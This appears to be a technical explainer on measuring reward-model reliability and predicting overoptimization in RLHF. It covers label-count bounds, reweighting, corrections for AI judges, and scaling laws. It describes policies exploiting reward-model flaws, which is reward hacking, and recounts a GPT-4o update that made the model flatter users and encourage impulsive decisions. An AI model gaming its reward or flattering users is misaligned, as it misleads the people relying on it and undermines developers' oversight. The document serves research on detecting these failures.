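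If trusted labels find no flaws in n randomly chosen responses, the 95% upper limit on the share of all responses that are flawed is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. If a share q is flawed, the chance that n random responses include no flawed one is (1 − q)^n, and setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the limit. If one of the n responses is flawed, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

Suppose a developer labels 3,000 random base-policy responses and finds nothing wrong. The flaw rate could still be 0.1%. If the reward model ranks flawed responses first, best-of-1,000 returns one whenever at least one appears among the 1,000 draws, which happens with probability

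1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The same flaw would reach the user 9.5% of the time with best-of-100 and 1.6% of the time with best-of-16. To keep the worst-case probability below a small δ, a developer needs about 3N/δ clean labels. For δ = 1%, that is 4,800 labels at N = 16 and 300,000 at N = 1,000. These figures assume that labellers notice every flaw. If they miss half, the developer needs twice as many labels.

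### Reweighting the holdout toward the optimized policy

A plain average of the reward model's error over the holdout estimates its error under the base policy. To estimate the error under the optimized policy, developers can weight each labelled response by its density ratio, which for best-of-N is N·u^(N−1) at rank u. At N = 16, a response at the 99th percentile has a weight of 13.8, and one at the median has a weight of 0.0005.

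A few top-ranked responses therefore dominate the average. The standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. It equals n/(1 + χ²), which for best-of-N is

n(2N − 1)/N²

After weighting, 1,000 labels count as about 438 at N = 4, 121 at N = 16, 31 at N = 64 and 2 at N = 1,000. At N = 64, the margin of error on the weighted average true reward is roughly ±0.35 standard deviations, compared with ±0.06 for the unweighted average.

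Even this number is too optimistic for rare flaws. If all 1,000 labels are clean, the rule of three with 31 effective labels gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of best-of-64 outputs that are flawed. But the reward model could score every flawed response above all the others. The true upper limit is then 17%, the chance that 64 draws include at least one response with a flaw rare enough for 1,000 labels to miss.

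Reweighting also can't account for responses absent from the sample, because they have no labels to weight. If 0.01% of responses have a flaw that the reward model always ranks first, best-of-1,000 returns a flawed response 9.5% of the time. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 labels contain no flawed response, so the developer gets an estimate of exactly zero and no sign that anything is missing. Most of the other samples contain one flawed response, with a weight of about 950, and give an estimate of about 95%. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate is correct, but almost no single sample gives an estimate close to 9.5%.

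### Correcting cheap labels with a few gold ones

An AI judge can label far more pairs than experts can, but its labels are biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, uses a few gold labels to measure that bias and subtract it. If M items have only a cheap label and n others have both a cheap and a gold label, then

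estimate = (average cheap label over the M items) − (average of cheap minus gold over the n items)

The 95% margin is 1.96 · √(s²/n + t²/M), where s² is the variance of the difference between the judge's labels and the gold labels, and t² is the variance of the judge's labels. When M is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term, so the method helps if the judge's errors vary less than the gold labels do.

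Suppose a developer wants to know how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. An AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and agrees with the reward model on 83% of them. The judge and experts both label another 400 pairs, chosen at random. The judge agrees with the reward model on 336 of these pairs (84%) and the experts agree on 308 (77%), so the judge overstates the reward model's accuracy by 7 points.

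| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone, 10,000 pairs | 83% | ±0.7 |
| Experts alone, 400 pairs | 77% | ±4.1 |
| Judge corrected by experts | 76% | ±3.3 |

The margin in the last row assumes that, judged against the expert labels, the judge wrongly accepted 36 of the reward model's choices and wrongly rejected 8. The developer would have needed about 640 expert labels to get the same margin without the judge. The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but the corrected estimate falls far outside it.

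Experiments with AI judges support the correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using GEMBA, a metric based on a language model. The 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to ranking measures, which combine many judgements about individual documents into one score per query.

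The savings depend on the judge's quality. Gao and colleagues show that with plenty of judge labels, the share of gold labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the judge's labels and the gold labels. A correlation of 0.67, as in the example above, saves about 45% if the developer scales the correction to suit the judge's quality, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half, however many labels the judge provides. This limit matters for strong reward models. In their experiments, larger reductions occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

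Chen and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They used 10% of the human votes as gold labels, 41 to 49 per chatbot pair, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the judge's uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The best corrected intervals contained it close to 90% of the time, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The usual interval from those human votes alone would have been about 23 to 26 points wide, so using these judges apparently didn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

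Scaling the correction should protect against a poor judge by giving a useless one a weight near zero, but the developer has to estimate that weight from the same few gold labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that for normally distributed data, the scaled version beats gold labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. In a test on protein data with 20 gold labels, the scaled version's 95% intervals contained the truth only 87% of the time. Estimating the weight on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves, brought coverage back to the level of the ordinary interval.

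The guarantee also requires gold labels that had no influence on the judge. A developer who tunes the judge's prompt until it matches the 400 expert verdicts will underestimate its bias. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a version for cases where the judge has to learn from the same labels. It trains on some of the labels and measures the bias on the rest, rotating which labels are held out.

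None of this removes distribution shift. The correction measures the judge's average bias on base-policy responses, and that bias may grow during optimization, as the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the correction toward a new distribution, but only when the density ratios are known and the original samples cover everything in it. The judge's labels can reveal a rare flaw that the judge recognizes. If both the judge and the reward model miss a flaw, only gold labels can reveal it, so only they count toward the sample size in the rule of three.

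### Choosing which responses to label

Random selection is the simplest way to get a valid interval, but it spends most labels on easy cases. Suppose a reward model is unsure about 5% of pairs and gets half of those right, while it gets 99% of the others right. Its accuracy is then 96.6%. Here is what 1,000 gold labels would show:

| Selection | Expected estimate | 95% margin | Valid interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
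| Random | 96.6% | ±1.1 | Yes |
| Stratified: 209 unsure pairs, 791 others | 96.6% | ±0.7 | Yes |
| Random draws that favour unsure pairs, reweighted | 96.6% | ±0.8 | Yes |
| Only the most uncertain pairs | 50% | ±3.1 | No |

Stratified selection divides the pairs into groups, samples at random within each, and weights each group's result by its known share of all pairs. The interval is valid even if the groups are badly chosen, though it may then be no narrower than with simple random sampling. The table uses the best possible split, which a developer could only approximate in advance.

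Uncertainty-guided selection can also give a valid interval if every pair has a known, positive chance of selection and the developer weights each label by the inverse of that chance. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) combine this approach with the correction for cheap labels in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*. They sample gold labels in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after the cheap predictions, and split one budget between gold labels and predictors of different cost.

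Many active-learning methods instead always pick the pair the reward model is least certain about. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose comparisons by how much the reward model should learn from them, or by how strongly several versions of it disagree. This makes sense for training but doesn't give a valid estimate of error. Pairs on which the reward model is confident have no chance of being selected, so no weighting can recover its accuracy on them. The estimate would therefore miss confident mistakes, which can do great harm under optimization.

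For rare flaws with high scores, the score is a better guide than uncertainty to which responses to label. In the earlier example, a flaw affects 0.1% of responses and always ranks first. If it is equally common on every prompt, a developer could draw 1,000 responses to each of three prompts, score them all, and label only the top-scoring response to each. This would reveal the flaw 95% of the time, as often as labelling 3,000 random responses, because the reward model ranks flawed responses first. The three labels describe best-of-1,000 on those prompts, so they would miss a flaw that only a stronger optimizer could reach.

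## How well held-out scores have predicted the result of training

Held-out accuracy helps a developer choose a reward model only if more accurate reward models produce better policies. Researchers test this by optimizing the same base policy against several reward models and comparing the results with each model's accuracy. In most of these tests, accuracy has predicted the results of best-of-N sampling better than the results of reinforcement learning.

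### Similar accuracy, different regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it. They optimized a small Llama model against each of the ten, using best-of-N and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. They then divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing against a substitute by the gain from optimizing against the gold model itself.

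The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also checked how the policy from the most accurate substitute ranked among the nine. They averaged 1 divided by that rank, which gives 1 if the most accurate substitute always produces the best policy and 0.5 if it always produces the second best. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Picking a substitute at random would give about 0.31.

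If a reward model's errors were pure noise, accuracy would be enough to predict the outcome. Suppose that the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. A pairwise accuracy of p then determines the share d of any gain in score that is a real gain in true reward:

d = sin²(π(p − ½))

An accuracy of 75% gives a share of 50%, and an accuracy of 90% gives about 90%. In this model, the true reward never falls, however hard one optimizes. The experiments did not match this prediction. As best-of-N selected harder, the gold reward hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly all the substitutes, including some of similar accuracy.

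Some changes to the test set improved prediction, mostly by small amounts:

- **More responses per prompt.** Ranking five responses instead of two raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the reported margins of error. For a fixed number of comparisons, extra responses helped best-of-N a little and PPO hardly at all.
- **Responses of the right quality.** For PPO, the most informative pairs contained one high-ranking and one middling response. For best-of-N, they contained a middling and a poor one. PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones.
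- **The same prompts as in training.** As the researchers rewrote more of the test prompts, accuracy became a worse predictor of PPO results. Best-of-N was less sensitive to this.

Sampling the test responses from the policy's own model did not reliably help. It lowered the correlation for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65. Base-policy responses don't seem essential for ranking reward models, but a developer still needs them to apply the theoretical bounds.

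Kim and colleagues (2025) give partly similar advice in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They recommend comparing many correct and incorrect responses from a variety of models, and keeping the two kinds as alike as possible except in correctness. They also found that the test designs that best predicted overoptimization were worse at predicting some other results of training.

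### A benchmark that predicts best-of-N better than training

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of their chosen responses on seven public tests. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for stronger models.

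They then trained the same model with PPO against 17 reward models. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs, while scoring a reward model of this size on the benchmark takes about eight minutes. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine public tests. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy. The best-of-16 and PPO columns are averages over different sets of tests, so they are not comparable.

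| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

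The benchmark scores separated the three bad reward models from the nine good ones but did not help in choosing among the nine. Eight of the nine scored between 55.5 and 68.5, and their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. Across all nine, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was −0.26.

The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best best-of-16 results. But training against them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the nine in the first row. The three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which started from the same Llama base model as the Tulu policy, but different developers then trained the two in different ways. A developer who picked the top scorer on RewardBench 2 would have ended up with the third-worst policy of the 17.

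It isn't clear why lineage matters so much. One of the three had the same training data as most of the reward models in the first row, so differences in data can't fully explain this. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own lineage slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy toward Llama's style, but the experiments don't test this.

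The choice of reward models can change the sign of the correlation. Across all 17 reward models, benchmark score and PPO result correlate at +0.72. Without the three trained on flipped preferences, the correlation is −0.72, although benchmark score still correlates at +0.65 with best-of-16 results for the same 14 models. Malik and colleagues found that other reward model benchmarks also predicted best-of-N well and PPO poorly. They reported the best checkpoint of each PPO run, so any later decline from overoptimization would not appear in these results.

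### Accurate scorers that train slowly

Best-of-N depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy very slowly. The speed depends on reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly drawn responses.

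In a simple model of training, every response y has its own logit, a number that determines its probability. Without a KL penalty, the logit changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

where π(y) is the response's current probability and the average is over the policy's responses. If all the likely responses get nearly the same score, every difference is close to zero and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times as long.

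In the boiled-egg example, suppose a reward model gave responses A to D scores of 8.03, 8.02, 8.01 and 8.00, and gave the apology 0. It would rank all five correctly, so best-of-N would work as well as with the true reward. Reinforcement learning would first train the policy to avoid the apology, which would raise the average true reward only from 5.71 to 5.77. After that, the average would rise very slowly because the remaining scores are so close together.

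Razin and colleagues tested this by training a policy, Pythia-2.8B, against six scorers, with a stronger reward model supplying the gold reward. Five were learned reward models, with accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own responses. The sixth was the gold reward with the gaps between response scores shrunk and their order unchanged. It was therefore perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned models.

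The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for a combination of variance and accuracy. Early in training, optimizing against a learned reward model worked better than optimizing against the gold reward.

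The negative correlation with accuracy isn't evidence of a general rule, because the researchers built the sixth scorer to be accurate and slow, and they say the relationship depends on which reward models one compares. The advantage of high variance is temporary. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on the learned reward models than for the policy trained directly on the gold reward, and under the learned models it could start to fall.

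High variance can also make an inaccurate reward model more misleading. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several policies against four public reward models. Training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but didn't produce the largest gain in gold reward because the model's accuracy was low. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking can be right for every developer.

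Reward variance is easy to measure before training, since it requires only scores on base-policy responses and no gold labels. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100, so developers have to put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The variance then gives some indication of how fast the policy will learn, but not of how far it can be optimized against the reward model before its true quality falls.

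### Errors that are harmless or helpful

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but some errors make no difference to training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Princeton group, uses the logit formula to sort errors by their effect. A response that scores below the policy's average usually loses probability, whether its score is slightly or far too low. Underrating it does little harm unless it is the best response available. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect at first, because π(y) is close to zero.

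Other errors can speed up learning. Suppose the policy often gives a mediocre answer that scores above average, and rarely gives the best one. The mediocre answer's probability grows faster at first because the policy gives it more often. Once the policy gives it almost every time, the policy has hardly any variation to learn from and progress nearly stops. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can prevent this.

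Shang and colleagues ran a simulation in which the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and all the others had −1. When trained on the true rewards, the policy settled on the mediocre response for a long time. When the mediocre response was wrongly scored at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. This scoring error saved more time when the best response was rarer at the start.

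A similar effect appeared in a language model that had to follow two instructions at once. Giving half credit for each instruction could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for following both could lead it to learn both. Both ways of scoring tended to work when the two instructions were about equally easy at the start.

The result about improbable responses covers only limited training, so it does not contradict the egg example, where a rare apology with a very high score ruins the policy. In the simple model, the proof requires the wrongly scored responses to start below a certain probability. That threshold shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 for each unit of training time, and no logit can change by more than 0.5 in one unit, so the theorem gives little reassurance about long training runs.

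Shang and colleagues' theory helps explain why accuracy is a poor guide, but it hasn't yet produced a good replacement. They used it to design a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a misranked pair if the worse response scores below the policy's average. They tested this measure by training four small language models against 13 reward models each, with another reward model as the gold reference. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and some correlations in the experiment were negative. Giving more weight to probable responses didn't consistently help.

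### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some AI judges explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, which offers another way to check them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The same small model was trained against each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model's average score on tests of reasoning, coding and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B and dropped sharply with RRM-32B.

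The judges' explanations differed in quality in a way that their verdicts did not show. In one example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone who froze during a presentation, but cites the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained against a judge that rewards bullet points can learn to add them without becoming more sympathetic. The researchers used a stronger model, Gemini-3-Pro, to check whether each explanation matched a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

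Lai and colleagues then measured how often each judge gave both the right verdict and the right reason. On HelpSteer3, this share had a correlation of 0.947 with the policy's performance after training, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. The pattern was similar on the other two benchmarks.

These correlations cover only seven judges, and much of the difference between them comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.90 for the combined measure and 0.81 for accuracy. Checking explanations caught a bad judge that accuracy had missed, but there is much less evidence that it ranks the other judges better than accuracy does. The method also requires trustworthy reference explanations, and the reason in a judge's explanation may not be what determined its verdict.

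In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, held-out agreement predicted one problem and missed another. On medical answers from the base policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with their panel of stronger models on 92.1% of rubric criteria, and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9%. GPT-OSS-120B was also safer to optimize against. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

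But the high agreement did not reveal that the rubrics were incomplete, because two graders can agree almost perfectly when they follow the same incomplete rubric. When they judged without the rubrics, the panel's models preferred the base policy to the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

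An early sample may still show what kinds of errors a policy will exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the wrongly awarded credits into three main types: the response met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or covered only a related point or the general topic. The share of each type barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other grader.

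### How far to trust the correlations

Most of these studies compare only a handful of reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses that are similar in general quality but differ in how well they suit a particular user. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy on this benchmark and the result was only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, though the paper describes accuracy as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. If accuracy had no relation to the result, six models would still show a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

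Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are statistically robust because they measured each reward model's accuracy on hundreds of response pairs. That makes the individual accuracies precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six data points. The results from Lai and colleagues have the same problem, because they cover only seven judges. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.88 for their correlation of 0.366, and from 0.68 to 0.99 for their correlation of 0.947.

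Another weakness is that the experiments by Wen and colleagues, Razin and colleagues, and Shang and colleagues used a reward model as the gold reference. If the gold model and the tested models share a bias, a policy that exploits it will look like a success. The ten models in the study by Wen and colleagues also differed only in how many of their training labels the researchers had reversed at random. Reward models from different developers also have different systematic biases, so accuracy may predict the result of training less well in practice than it did in that study.

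In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models using different reward models and asked people on a crowdsourcing platform to compare the results, rather than using a simulated reference. They then tested 12 reward model metrics across 12 domains to find which best predicted those human preferences. Lai and colleagues point out that the training method was DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses. So the experiment doesn't show how a reward model performs when it has to score new responses from a policy that keeps changing.

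Correlations across a wide range of reward models also overstate how useful a benchmark is for choosing among the best. If benchmark scores and training results are jointly normal with an overall correlation of 0.87, the correlation is only 0.59 among the top tenth of reward models by benchmark score. An overall correlation of 0.61 falls to 0.30 in the same group. A benchmark is therefore more useful for rejecting bad reward models than for picking the best of the strong candidates that developers usually choose among.

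### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two accounts of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

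According to the second account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, a comparison on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over these impressions because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

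None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test couldn't make up for this because it measured whether users liked the model, and the new reward signal was based on the same thing. A flattering answer could therefore do well in both training and testing.

OpenAI did not publish the held-out accuracy of its reward signals, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have revealed the problem. High accuracy at predicting users' ratings would not have been reassuring, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, according to OpenAI. Testing each reward signal separately would also have missed any problem caused by how the signals were combined.

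Public accounts this detailed are rare. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) also describes evaluations that missed a decline in quality that users had noticed, but infrastructure bugs caused that decline, not a faulty reward.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said that behavioural problems could now block a release even when the A/B tests looked good.

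## Trial optimization and extrapolation

Held-out accuracy is measured before anyone optimizes against the reward model. A developer can learn more by running a small amount of optimization, checking with gold labels whether the true reward rose, and extrapolating the trend to the amount planned for the real run. Most of these trials use best-of-N sampling, which requires no training and lets the developer increase optimization in small, known steps.

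### Running a pilot

The developer draws a pool of responses to each prompt, say 64, and scores them all with the reward model. The same pool shows what best-of-N would return for every N up to 64. Sort the m responses in a pool from lowest to highest score. The response in position k then wins a random group of N with probability

C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(m, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold labels with these weights gives the true reward at each N, with less noise than drawing a few separate groups. For N = 16, the top response out of 64 wins 25% of groups and the top ten together win 96%, so most of the pool needs no gold labels at that N.

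The developer then plots the averages against the amount of optimization, fits a curve and finds its maximum. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm instead solves directly for the N at which the true reward stops rising, using one set of responses with both scores and true rewards. Like any method that reweights responses, it becomes unreliable at large N. To predict the true reward at those values, the developer has to assume a shape for the curve.

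### Two curves for overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted one curve to best-of-N and another to reinforcement learning, measuring optimization by d = √KL. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model's average score rises roughly in proportion to d during much of reinforcement learning. A small change in the policy shifts the average score in proportion to the size of the change, but shifts the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size, which would explain this pattern.

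With the true reward measured from the base policy's average, the curves are:

- best-of-N: true gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-N, α is the initial rate at which the true reward rises, and a larger β makes the curve bend down sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to failures on responses unlike the reward model's training data, because simple independent noise would slow the rise but not reverse it. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near d = 0 because its slope there is infinite.

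A reward model with 6 billion parameters provided gold labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For best-of-N, both α and β followed roughly logarithmic trends. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and β fell as the reward model grew. A developer could therefore measure the coefficients for several small reward models and estimate where the peak would be for a larger one.

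More preference data gave higher gold scores, but α and β followed no clean trend as the amount of data changed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance, and four passes over the same data were no better than one. Gao and colleagues also found no satisfactory curve for the reward model's own score.

The curves average over many prompts, and results on a single prompt can look different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, and best-of-30,000 chose one about a pothole. The gold model rated the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so its ratings were also imperfect.

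The best evidence for extrapolation is a prediction the researchers made in advance. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, a KL of about 6, and then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, a KL of about 10. The curve predicted the new results well. Their extrapolation of the reinforcement learning curve from low to high KL was a weaker test because they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose the formula.

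### Locating the peak

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If a pilot gives α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, with the true reward measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the peak is at d = 2, a KL of 4.

| N | KL | d | Predicted true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
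| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

A real pilot would give only rough estimates of α and β. Suppose the developer fits the curve to the results at N = 4 and N = 16, and the measured gain at N = 16 is off by 0.03, which is about one standard error with 1,100 labelled outputs. The estimated peak moves to N = 54 if the measurement is too low and to N = 850 if it is too high.

Missing the peak by this much would reduce the true gain only slightly, because the curve is nearly flat there. The gain is 0.79 at N = 54 and 0.77 at N = 850. The larger risk is that the real curve has a different shape.

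For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so its location is more sensitive to the coefficients than it is for best-of-N. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL of 20. Raising β by 10% moves it to 13, and lowering β by 10% moves it to 35. The same changes move the KL of the best-of-N peak by only about a fifth.

### Training without an explicit reward model

DPO and related methods train the policy directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, but overoptimization still occurs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths. Instead of using gold labels, they had GPT-4 judge whether each model's summary was better than the one in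 the dataset. As the KL grew, the win rate generally rose and then fell. In runs with weak penalties, it peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. These two formulas can agree within a pilot's range and diverge outside it, so a good fit doesn't show which one to extrapolate.

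Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that are missing from the preference data. Suppose a dataset contains two responses, and annotators preferred each one once. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy makes the two equally likely. The policy could give each 50%, or it could give both the same tiny probability and put nearly all the probability on a third response that nobody has judged.

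Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied preferences was strongly related to the win rate, so a developer watching them would have had little warning of the decline. To find the peak, the developer would have to gold-label outputs from several checkpoints saved during the first pass through the data.

### How much optimization the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. It has a large universe of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt,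 and can move the policy by a KL of at most K from a base policy that ignores rewards. Whatever method the developer uses,

true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the data. For the KL limit, let R be the true reward of the chosen response and μ its average under the base policy. A standard inequality for relative entropy says that for any t > 0,

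t · (true gain) ≤ K + log E[e^(t(R − μ))]

where E is the average under the base policy. For normal rewards, the last term is at most t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit depends on how many relevant responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Choosing any other response gains nothing on average, because the comparisons carry no information about it. A policy can therefore do no better than return the best relevant response in the data. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

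Aouad and colleagues also give a method whose gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound for large budgets. It ranks √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, then draws about e^K of the relevant ones at random and returns the highest-ranked of those. Noisy labels don't change this result in the limit, because each response is compared many times and the noise averages out.

They advise letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization because the data can't support it. For best-of-N, KL is about log N − 1, so with ten times as many comparisons, N can be about ten times as large. The benefit is modest. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain from 3.9, reached at K = 7.6, to 4.5, reached at K = 9.9.

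The formula gives K's growth rate but not a usable value, because p is a stylized measure of how much comparisons for one prompt help with another. It also doesn't explain why the true reward falls after the peak. If the reward model scored each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, a larger KL budget could never lower the expected true reward under the formula's assumptions. The decline must therefore come from reward models that make poorer use of their data than this.

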